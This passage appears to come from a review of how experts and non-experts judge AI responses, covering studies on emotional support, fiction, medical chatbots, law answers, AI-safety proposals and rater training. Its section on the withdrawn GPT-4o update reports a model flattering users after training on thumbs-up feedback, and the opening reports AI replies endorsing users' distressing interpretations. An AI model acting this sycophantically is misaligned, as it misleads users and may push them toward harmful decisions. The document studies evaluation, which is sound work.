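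Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't respect them. A reply could soothe them ("That sounds hurtful"), reframe the event ("Could she have been exhausted?"), or endorse their interpretation ("She clearly doesn't respect you"). Chi and colleagues worry about endorsement because it may strengthen an interpretation that is making the person miserable. Endorsement is also easy to confuse with soothing, since both can sound warm.

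They had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts without special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two AI models scored the responses. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version endorsed less and reframed more. The friend and therapist versions differed modestly in endorsement, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

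Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to judge 90 of the responses, three for each of 30 posts. Each person read one post and its three responses in random order, without knowing how the responses had been produced. They marked which of nine specific behaviours, three from each category, each response contained. Two evaluators from a university counselling programme independently marked 60 of the same responses.

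| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained evaluators (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of a single non-expert (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Non-expert majority finds a behaviour that both trained evaluators found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Non-expert majority finds nothing where both trained evaluators found nothing | 59% | 80% | 86% |

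The non-experts detected 18 of 30 instances of endorsement (60%), counting each of the three endorsing behaviours separately in each response. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The non-experts missed the other 12 even though the questionnaire asked about the behaviours directly, so their giving endorsement little weight does not easily explain the misses.

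Chi and colleagues conclude that non-experts have particular trouble detecting endorsement. The last two rows of the table suggest a somewhat different explanation. Under the standard model used earlier for the eye specialists, the detection rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 for all three categories. By this measure, the non-expert majority could tell endorsing from non-endorsing responses about as well as it could tell soothing from non-soothing ones, but it used a higher cut point for saying that endorsement was present. If that is right, asking non-experts which of two responses agrees more with the user's account would recover some of the endorsement they missed with the yes-or-no question. However, this estimate uses majority votes, and individual non-experts were much less consistent about endorsement than about the other two categories.

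The trained evaluators were not a firm standard either. They agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 and an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.64. The 30 instances are the ones both of them marked, so they are probably among the clearest, but a third trained evaluator might also have missed some. When Chi and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group, the non-experts agreed with the trained evaluators at 0.41, about as well as the two trained evaluators agreed with each other. However, averaging removes some random error, which inflates the 0.41.

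### Why the helpfulness ratings were so similar

The non-experts also rated how helpful each response was from 0 to 4. The default responses averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have no reason to prefer the therapist version.

People may have rated the responses alike because they could not see the endorsement, because they saw it and did not mind, or because the difference was too small to show in the average ratings. In the full set of responses, the friend version agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version did. Even if readers took half a point off every time a response agreed, the friend version's average would fall by less than 0.07 relative to the therapist version's, which the study was too small to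 detect.

Readers who did not mind endorsement may also have been right, since Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it can be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly. The study did not follow anyone to see whether endorsement left them worse off. Its participants read strangers' posts, so it doesn't show how people in distress judge responses to their own posts. It gives good reason to ask about endorsement separately from helpfulness, but not to treat every endorsing response as bad.

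Chi and colleagues asked only the non-experts about helpfulness, so it is unclear whether trained evaluators would have rated the three versions differently. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) suggests they might not have. General users and therapists both rated AI answers to mental health questions higher than licensed therapists' answers on qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect. Participants who correctly recognised the AI answers still rated them higher. Expertise may therefore matter less when evaluators give an overall impression than when they look for a specific behaviour.

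### Trained writers and ordinary readers

The clearest evidence of different standards comes from a study of fiction. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 trained writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words, and AI models wrote passages with the same content. The writers and 131 college-educated non-experts then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

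In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages by the author. In the other, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of each of 30 living authors. Three experts and five non-experts judged which passage in each pair was better written and, with the author's original in front of them, which was closer to its style. The majority decided the result.

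| Share of pairs in which the human passage won | Experts | Non-experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI with instructions only | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 |
| Writing quality, AI after fine-tuning | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |
| Closeness to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 72.0% | 52.7% | 19.3 |
| Closeness to the author's style, AI after fine-tuning | 18.9% | 20.0% | −1.1 |

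After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI's writing in 62% of pairs and non-experts in 69%. The gap narrowed mainly because the experts switched from preferring human writing to preferring the AI's. Their preference for human writing fell by 45 points, compared with 13 for the non-experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language that had put the experts off. The earlier formula predicts this result when one response improves on the qualities that matter to both groups. However, the two conditions involved different sets of authors and models, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change.

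The paper's abstract describes non-experts as consistently preferring AI writing, but this preference is clear only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they chose the AI passage in 56% of 150 pairs, which could easily be chance. They also agreed poorly with one another, with kappas of 0.07 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts on writing quality. Some may have chosen almost at random, while others may have had firm but opposing tastes that cancelled out. The 56% therefore does not establish that the public has a settled taste for AI prose.

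### The reasons they gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked everyone to explain each choice in a few sentences and to quote from the passages. Non-experts tended to praise writing that was fluent, well organised or easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the non-experts' 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and the rhythm of sentences, and they criticised repetition and overwriting.

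Experts sometimes picked out the same fault. In a passage imitating Annie Ernaux, a narrator and her father feel out of place in an expensive restaurant. Two experts independently objected that one version kept explaining their discomfort, while the other let the reader work it out from details such as the narrator not knowing what yogurt was. A non-expert who preferred the version with more explanation might not have noticed the explaining, or might have liked it.

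In another pair, one passage used internet slang and a conversational style. An expert praised this distinctive voice for showing what the character was like. A non-expert also remarked on the conversational style, but found it hard to follow and preferred the simpler passage. Because the non-expert had already noticed the style, pointing it out would not have changed their choice.

The explanations are weaker evidence about what people failed to see. Someone may feel that a sentence is clumsy without being able to name the problem, and creative writing courses teach people to name such problems. People also give mistaken reasons for their choices, as the trained beer tasters did. Showing non-experts the experts' criticisms and asking them to choose again would be a stronger test.

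### When a different taste is a mistake

Whether the non-experts were wrong depends on what the comparison was for. One of them complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The complaint is a mistake if the goal is to judge which passage sounds more like Wallace, but it is useful for learning which one the reader would rather keep reading, and a publisher might care about that more than about an expert's opinion.

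The results for style support this distinction. When evaluators had the author's original to compare with, the gap between experts and non-experts was 19 points, compared with 39 points for writing quality. Having a definite criterion and an example may have narrowed the gap by leaving less room for personal taste. If the human passages really were closer to the originals, experts still did better, but the study didn't independently measure how close they were.

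There is a case for trusting the experts on writing quality. They had read more, they could say why they preferred a passage, and they agreed with one another. Non-experts may also have settled for whatever was easiest to read quickly, and might choose differently in a book they had paid for. People who read a lot may learn to enjoy writing they once found difficult. If so, the experts' choices predict what other readers would like with more experience.

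But agreement among experts may only reflect similar training. One of the writers compared the "homogenizing voice" of AI to the effect of American creative writing programmes. The experts were also judging passages by people with backgrounds much like their own, and they were less sure of their standards than their choices suggest. In interviews after the study, one writer admitted looking mainly for readability, which is close to the reason many non-experts gave, and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more original one.

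In Coyne's terms, a developer that consults readers to learn what they enjoy has no grounds for calling their taste an error. A developer that wants a model to write original literature needs experts, but should say whose idea of literature it is adopting. Short passages are a limited test for either purpose, because a style that is pleasant for 400 words may become tiresome over a novel.

In other cases, people apply a standard of their own to a factual question. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes how people in urban India judged conversations with two medical chatbots. Participants expected a consultation to end in treatment and repeatedly took advice to rest as doing nothing. If the only advice was to go home, one asked, "why would I take time from work and go to the doctor?" A chatbot that refused to prescribe medication therefore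 seemed less useful to them than one that did not.

These participants understood the advice to rest, but if rest was the right treatment, their preference should not count as evidence that a prescription was better. It is still evidence about whether patients will accept the advice. A developer could keep the recommendation and change how the chatbot explains it, for example by saying what rest does and which symptoms would call for medication. Training on the participants' choices alone would push the chatbot towards prescribing.

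### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was sycophantic shows how hard it can be to tell a missed fault from a different standard. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

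Before the release, users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was off, and their impressions were the only reason to hold the update back.

Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

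However, the testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy. They noticed a difference and disliked it, but could not tell OpenAI what to fix. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks did not test for it.

Their impression turned out to be right, but OpenAI does not say how many testers shared it, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If testers often have such misgivings, this one was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. The episode is a reason to investigate experts' vague concerns, but it doesn't show how often those concerns should override users' preferences.

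The user tests are equally hard to interpret. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether people failed to notice that the model was flattering them or noticed and enjoyed it. A user who has just received praise for a business plan is also badly placed to judge whether the plan deserved it. Some of the harms that OpenAI describes, such as encouraging impulsive actions, might become apparent only after the user acts on the advice.

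After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. One such test could give the model a bad plan and check whether it says the plan is bad. An evaluator would then need to know that the plan was bad, but would no longer have to work out what was wrong with the model from a general feeling of unease.

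## When experts disagree with one another

When researchers say that a non-expert chose the wrong response, they often mean only that an expert chose the other one. This is a fair test if a second expert would have agreed with the first, but on some questions two experts agree barely more often than they would by chance.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this problem in *TASTE* when they built a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so there was no answer key. They used the preferences of experienced researchers as the reference standard, so they first had to find out how far those researchers agreed.

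### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in groups of three, and four researchers read each group. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence about the group as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for working alone and another four for discussion.

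Baig and colleagues treated a higher score as a preference, so a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 3 counted as choosing the first. They then checked how often the two researchers in the other pair had the same preference. This is a better test than agreement within a pair, because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. They excluded ties, so guessing would produce 50% agreement.

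| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The paper's main result is a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this combines two changes, adding discussion and counting only confident judgments. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all judgments. Counting only confident judgments, without discussion, raised it to 59%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for confident judgments made after discussion.

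Discussion may have helped the researchers learn which of their judgments to trust, without improving those judgments overall. Before discussion, confident judgments matched the other pair's about 7 points more often than the rest did, and afterwards the difference was about 24 points. A researcher who hears a good objection might keep the same score but feel less sure of it.

The 68% is based on only 58 comparisons and the 59% on 70, so the difference could easily be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and agreed with the other pair on 62% of them, compared with 59% of that researcher's initial judgments. Baig and colleagues also averaged each confident researcher's initial scores with their partner's, which gave only 57% agreement. This is some evidence that talking adds information that averaging does not, although it is based on just 44 comparisons.

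### From 135 proposals to 92 clear cases

Baig and colleagues' second filter was the size of the preference. When they kept only confident, post-discussion judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, but only 18 comparisons remained.

They also compared proposals from different groups to get more pairs. Often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so they randomly drew an outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. By this measure, the two-point filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

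The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the set to 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Outside scores favoured the same proposal as the original researcher 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs in which the outside scores were tied. The models are compared against this estimate of human performance.

Baig and colleagues think the estimate is slightly low, because the two outside scores may come from people who use the scale differently, much as eye specialists have different cut points. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals. However, they tested the filters on the same judgments that went into the final set, so agreement on new proposals might be lower.

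The 77% figure also comes from an unusual set of cases. Of the 285 untied comparisons within the original groups of three after discussion, only 18 (6%) passed both filters. The rest include the close calls on which someone choosing between proposals would most want advice. An AI model that matched the researchers on all 92 pairs would have shown that it recognises what they see as large differences in quality, but not that it can choose between two reasonable proposals.

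Filtering by confidence also affects whose judgments count. Six of the ten researchers supplied all the preferences in the final set, and one supplied 38 of the 92. A researcher who is often sure and uses the whole scale therefore influences the standard much more than a cautious one, even if their judgment is no better.

In August 2026, the best-scoring of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others scored between 41% and 59%, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. Disputed preferences don't fully explain the low scores, since Fable 5 reached only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the outside scores supported the original researcher's preference. But the models judged alone, without the kind of discussion the researchers had.

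### Sixteen law professors

Law professors seem to agree more. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked sixteen American professors of contract law to compare short answers to 40 questions that students might ask after class. The professors had written some of the answers, and the AI systems Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM had written the rest. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, without knowing who had written either one. They could not declare a tie and never judged their own answers.

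Professors chose the AI system's answer over another professor's about 75% of the time. Salinas and colleagues also measured how often two professors agreed when choosing between a Gemini answer and a colleague's. They agreed about 77% of the time on questions about the policy behind a rule, 68% on questions about a particular case or statute, and 65% on both general doctrine and hypothetical cases.

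Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors shared a professional standard, but their main test of this is weak. They compared agreement on each pair of answers with a minimum calculated from the votes on that pair, and found that agreement was usually well above it. But under their formulas, agreement can never fall below this minimum. If four professors split two against two, for example, the minimum is zero while two of the six pairings of professors agree, so even an evenly divided group passes the test.

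A more useful comparison is with professors who have nothing in common except a tendency to prefer Gemini's answers. If each chose Gemini 75.9% of the time, the average in the study, two of them would agree on

0.759² + 0.241² ≈ 63% of pairs.

The 77% for policy questions is well above this, but the 65% for doctrine and hypothetical cases is not.

Other results in the study are better evidence that the professors shared a standard. All sixteen preferred the AI answers overall without knowing which these were, so they must have been responding to something in the text. Their colleagues' answers also fared very differently against the AI systems, with one professor winning only 3% of comparisons and another 51%. These rates should have been much closer together if everyone had judged purely by private taste. The professors may have shared a preference for longer answers, which tended to win,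 but the AI answers won more often than their length and style predicted.

### Why the two fields may differ

AI safety researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time and law professors 65% to 77% of the time, partly because of the material they were judging. The professors compared answers that often differed a lot in quality, while the researchers compared proposals from a single AI system that had already discarded its weaker attempts. The professors might agree much less often if both answers were good.

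Contract law also has more settled answers. The professors who wrote the questions marked 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, and said the casebook covered 29. All 16 taught from that casebook, whose three authors also co-wrote the paper. Sharing a textbook gives people common criteria and can also give them the same blind spots. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, so contracts professors in general may agree less.

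But settled doctrine cannot be the whole explanation, because the professors agreed most on policy questions, which often have no single right answer. Perhaps both answers to a doctrinal question were often correct, so the professors had to choose between them based on small differences in wording, while policy answers differed more in quality. With only ten questions of each kind, the ranking could also be partly due to chance.

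Feedback may matter too. A contracts professor hears similar questions every year, marks exams on them and can check an answer against what courts have decided. The professors in the study had held tenure for a median of 16 years. An AI safety researcher seldom finds out whether a rejected proposal would have worked, and the most experienced researcher in the safety study had been in the field for four years. Neither study tested the effect of feedback, but without it, researchers could disagree for years without learning who was right.

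The tasks also differed greatly in size. The professors compared answers of roughly 90 words and took about 45 seconds per pair in trial runs. The research proposals were two or three times as long, and a researcher judging one had to predict how several months of work would turn out. Such a prediction depends on many separate judgments, and two experts can differ on any of them.

### Errors, unclear criteria and reasonable disagreement

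To find out why the AI safety researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues recorded their discussions and had Fable 5, an AI model, sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The percentages for each cause are approximate because they depend on the model's reading of the transcripts.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
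| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Sharing the earlier work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewriting the proposal |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | Doing the research |
| They weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | A decision about the weights |
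| Other causes | 19% | |

Misreading is the clearest case of careless error. It caused about one disagreement in six, even though the researchers were specialists who knew they would have to discuss their scores. Not knowing about earlier work is a gap in expertise, and shows that an expert in a field may not be an expert on every proposal in it. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower specialities.

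Careless or unstable judgments also show up when experts repeat a task. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight.

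Changes of one point can undo a narrow preference. If scores moved independently at these rates, a one-point preference between two proposals would reverse about 9% of the time and become a tie another 23%. A two-point preference could become a tie but not reverse. This somewhat supports the two-point filter in TASTE, because a one-point difference between two experts may be no larger than the change in one expert's scores from one season to the next.

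Unclear criteria are easiest to recognise when the same experts agree on one question but disagree on another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, three communication specialists rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They used four published or newly written rating schemes with 21 questions in total, and received only a brief overview of each scheme.

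Agreement between pairs of specialists, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 depending on the question and the pair, with a median of 0.58. It was high for behaviour that a reader can point to, such as giving practical advice (0.77) or exploring the other person's experiences and feelings (0.76), but low for whether the reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences (0.29). Kumar and colleagues attribute such differences to how clearly each question defines what to look for, and note that some questions can lead evaluators to guess what the writer intended.

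Kappa can be low even when the question is clear. The specialists also had a low kappa (0.28) on whether replies were easy to understand, but this may be because almost all the replies were, an imbalance that would lower kappa as it did for the mammogram readers. Clearer definitions and practice would probably raise some of the other kappa values. Kumar and colleagues regard their own values as a lower bound, because researchers in this field usually train evaluators together until they reach an agreed level of reliability.

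Evaluators may still reasonably disagree after they have reread the material and settled what the question means. Baig and colleagues summarise a discussion in which one researcher favoured a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while the other marked it down for lacking novelty. Each understood the other's reason but kept their own ranking. They weighted the same qualities differently, so neither had made a mistake that more care would have corrected.

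Lin and colleagues argue that much disagreement between experts is of this kind, and that developers should represent several expert views instead of averaging them into one. They also found that experts' descriptions of their own criteria did little to help predict their scores. When the researchers added these descriptions to the information used to adjust an AI model to each expert, the model matched the scores less well for seven of the nine experts. They suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. This is possible, but the study's method may instead explain the result, because the experts described their criteria after scoring and the test used one small model and one way of adjusting it.

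Disagreements about expected results are harder to classify. Two researchers who disagree about whether a technique will work cannot both be right, but both may be reasoning well from what is known at the time. For a developer, this resembles a difference in how the researchers weigh considerations until someone runs the experiment. After that, it is an ordinary error by one of them.

### When a consensus can serve as the standard

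Expert consensus is a better reference standard when the experts judge separately. If three specialists in medicines reject the same response, the second and third judgments may add little evidence if they came after the most senior specialist had spoken. TASTE guards against this by including a comparison with researchers outside the discussion, though this cannot rule out errors that everyone in the field shares.

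Agreement among experts is also useful only if their ratings measure what the developer wants to know. Several questions in the study by Kumar and colleagues were about whether a reply would make the person who had shared a problem feel understood, validated or cared for. For six of these questions, the researchers had that person's own ratings. The specialists agreed fairly well with one another, but their ratings barely matched the person's, with a median kappa of 0.11. Crowd workers' ratings matched better, at 0.33.

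A developer who wants to know how replies make people feel therefore has some reason to prefer the crowd here. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the people seeking support tended to give high ratings, perhaps out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. The specialists may also have rated more strictly but ranked the replies in a similar order. But the specialists' agreement with one another does not show that they could tell how the person felt.

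Low agreement among experts limits what their choices can show about anyone else, even when the experts are answering the right question. The table gives four of the study's questions. The crowd's figures are slightly inflated because they compare the crowd with the median of the three specialists' ratings, which removes some individual error.

| Question about the reply | Specialists with one another | Crowd workers with specialists |
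|---|---|---|
| Does it try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Is it relevant to the conversation? | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's experiences? | 0.29 | 0.37 |

On the first question, the specialists largely agreed with one another and the crowd workers often differed from them, so the crowd probably missed something. On the last question, the crowd workers agreed with the specialists about as often as the specialists agreed with one another, so a crowd worker who disagreed with one specialist might well have agreed with another.

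A simple calculation shows how severe this limit can be for pairwise comparisons. Suppose that one response in every pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 77% of the time, p is about 87%. If they agree 53% of the time, as the AI safety researchers did at first, p is only about 62%. A non-expert who always picked the better proposal would then disagree with an expert about 38% of the time, and a developer who treated the expert's choices as correct would record those disagreements as the non-expert's errors.

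A developer would also need many comparisons to tell a capable non-expert from one who was guessing. Someone as good as these experts would match them 53% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guessed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 2,200 comparisons. If the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time, about 25 would be enough.

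Baig and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with human ones, without the discussion or the confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. The two kinds could have been equally good, or one could have been better without the researchers being able to tell. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise. Where experts disagree this much, a developer who wants to know whether non-experts miss faults could plant a known error in one response of each pair, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the experts agreeing.

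## Selecting and training evaluators

A developer can plant known errors in responses to find out which evaluators miss them. It then has to decide whether to replace those evaluators or train them, and what the training should cover.

The three non-experts in the earlier dosing example judged by clarity because they did not know the doses. Through selection, the developer could test applicants and hire only those who know the doses. Through subject teaching, it could teach the non-experts the right doses. Rater calibration would have them practise applying the developer's criteria, so that they put a correct dose ahead of clear writing. Confidence calibration would teach them to recognise when they are guessing.

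These remedies change different things. Selection changes whose judgments the developer collects, without changing how anyone judges. Rater calibration mainly changes criterion weights and cut points, though it may also raise sensitivity by showing evaluators where to look. Subject teaching helps evaluators see faults they could not see before. Confidence calibration changes how sure evaluators say they are, but not their choices. Rater calibration alone would do little for the three non-experts, because they would agree that the dose matters most but still not know which dose was right.

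### Frame-of-reference training

The best-studied kind of rater calibration is frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for people who rate job performance. It tries to give everyone the same idea of what good, middling and poor work looks like. A developer could adapt it to AI responses in five steps:

1. The trainer defines each dimension. Accuracy, for example, might mean that every factual claim is true, whatever the tone.
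2. The trainer shows anchored examples, which are responses that experts have already scored. One answer about sleep might earn 5 for accuracy, another 3 because it overstates the evidence, and another 1 because it recommends an unsafe dose of a sleeping pill.
3. Evaluators score some new responses on their own.
4. They compare their scores with the experts' reference scores.
5. The group discusses the largest errors and what caused them, then practises again.

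Two meta-analyses have combined the experiments on this method. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found that it raised rating accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained evaluator is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones by the first estimate and about 69% by the second. The method therefore works on average, but many untrained evaluators are still more accurate than many trained ones.

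Accuracy in these studies usually means how closely an evaluator's scores match those of experts. Evaluators who learn the experts' standard will therefore look more accurate even where the experts are wrong.

Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the most improved was Borman's differential accuracy, which uses the correlation between an evaluator's scores and the reference scores across the people being rated. A change in severity alone cannot produce this gain, so the result is encouraging for pairwise comparisons. The evidence is indirect, though, because evaluators in this research typically score performances one at a time.

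Whether training makes evaluators more accurate depends on what it teaches. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, training about common rating errors, both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every score, but it did not improve accuracy. Evaluators can therefore learn to make their scores look less biased without making them more accurate. A warning not to favour long responses might have the same effect if evaluators just start choosing short ones.

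Practice seems to be one of the useful parts of the method. *Rater training* tested the parts separately and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. It also criticised earlier studies for using weak control groups, which made it too easy for training to show a benefit. The figures of 0.83 and 0.50 may therefore be partly due to poor comparisons.

### Trials in which training failed or helped only some people

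In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to judge trainees suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on how the tools performed. Surgeons may already share a fairly clear idea of a good knot, leaving little for the training to align, but the trial could also have missed a small benefit.

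Medical schools have had mixed results too. They often test students at a series of stations where an examiner watches each student examine a patient or an actor. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of how schools prepare these examiners. Some found modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change. Newble and colleagues (1980) gave 18 examiners either no further training, a 30-minute session, or that session plus two hours of analysis and discussion. Two months later, the training had not significantly improved their agreement, but with about six examiners in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

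Thampy and colleagues found that when training helped, the benefit was clearest for borderline performances. In some studies, training also made examiners stricter. Greater strictness can decide whether a student passes, and it might also affect whether evaluators label a response as harmful or acceptable. It should matter much less when they compare two responses.

Examiners' opinions of their training are a poor guide to whether it worked. In one study in the review, 200 examiners completed an online course, and 86.5% agreed that it helped them award overall grades, but this doesn't show that their grading improved.

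Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, examined who benefits from training. In their study, 36 physical therapists watched videos of someone playing a student who tests a patient's hip strength, and scored 15 items from 0 to 2. None of the therapists had examined students in this way before. The training group had two 90-minute online sessions of discussion and feedback, while the control group only studied the scoring guide. The table separates therapists whose initial agreement with the correct scores was below 0.6 from those at or above it.

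| Agreement with the correct scores (weighted kappa) | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low at the start, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Low at the start, self-study | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| High at the start, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| High at the start, self-study | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Among evaluators who scored low at the start, both groups improved at first, but only the trained group kept its gain. The 11 who scored high at the start didn't improve, but a group that small is only weak evidence that training doesn't help good evaluators. Across all 36 people, the trained group did not improve significantly more than the control group (p = 0.16), although it did among the low scorers (p = 0.02). A developer with a limited budget would benefit from testing evaluators first and training the weakest.

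Watari and colleagues suggest another reason why nobody reached near-perfect agreement. Some items depend on how hard and in what direction the student presses, which a video cannot fully show. Evaluators cannot use discussion to recover evidence that is missing from the material they are judging.

### Three ways to teach one measurement

Training doesn't need to be elaborate if the task is simple. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, Goedegebuure, Boellaard and colleagues (2026) taught radiologists to measure a short section of the urethra just below the prostate. The length of this section helps predict whether a man will be incontinent after surgery to remove the prostate.

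Participants measured 20 scans before training and the same 20 a week after it ended. One group received only written instructions with illustrations. Another worked through 40 practice cases over a month and got written feedback on each. A third did the same 40 cases in a six-hour online session, with experts correcting their measurements as they went. Of the 99 people who enrolled, 81 finished.

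| Training | Agreement before (intraclass correlation) | Agreement after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.3 mm | 2.2 mm |
| Self-study with feedback | 0.54 | 0.76 | 3.3 mm | 2.1 mm |
| Expert-led session | 0.52 | 0.74 | 3.3 mm | 2.2 mm |

Accuracy improved in every group, with no significant difference between the methods. The error is the distance from the average of two experts' measurements, and the two experts also differed from each other. If all experts were equally precise, a third should differ from that average by about 1.7 mm. By that rough estimate, training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the participants and an expert.

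The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from measuring the same scans twice. Goedegebuure and colleagues think participants were unlikely to remember individual scans, but participants could still have improved through practice. The finding that the three methods are about equally good is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much each one helps.

The radiologists also measured one scan at a time, in millimetres, rather than comparing scans. In every group, the average measurement rose by about 1 mm after training, which suggests that people partly learned where the section begins and ends. Constant errors of that kind cancel out in a comparison, so some of the rise in agreement would disappear if the task were to compare scans. Developers therefore cannot expect instructions to improve pairwise choices between AI responses by as much.

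Goedegebuure and colleagues attribute the similar results to the simplicity of the task, and cite research suggesting that complex tasks need more guidance, practice and feedback. The participants also knew the anatomy already. Most were radiologists who specialised in the prostate, although 40% had never made this measurement, so they needed a definition more than subject teaching. Written instructions may be enough for a lawyer who has to learn what a developer means by "complete", but they won't teach a crowd worker the law.

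### Learning to recognise machine writing

Brief training did little to help people recognise AI text in an early experiment. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked non-experts whether a person or a machine had written various stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained people did no better than guessing at telling human text from that of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers then tried three quick kinds of training: detailed instructions, examples with explanations, and pairs of human and machine texts. The best raised accuracy to only 55%, and none produced a significant improvement across all three kinds of text.

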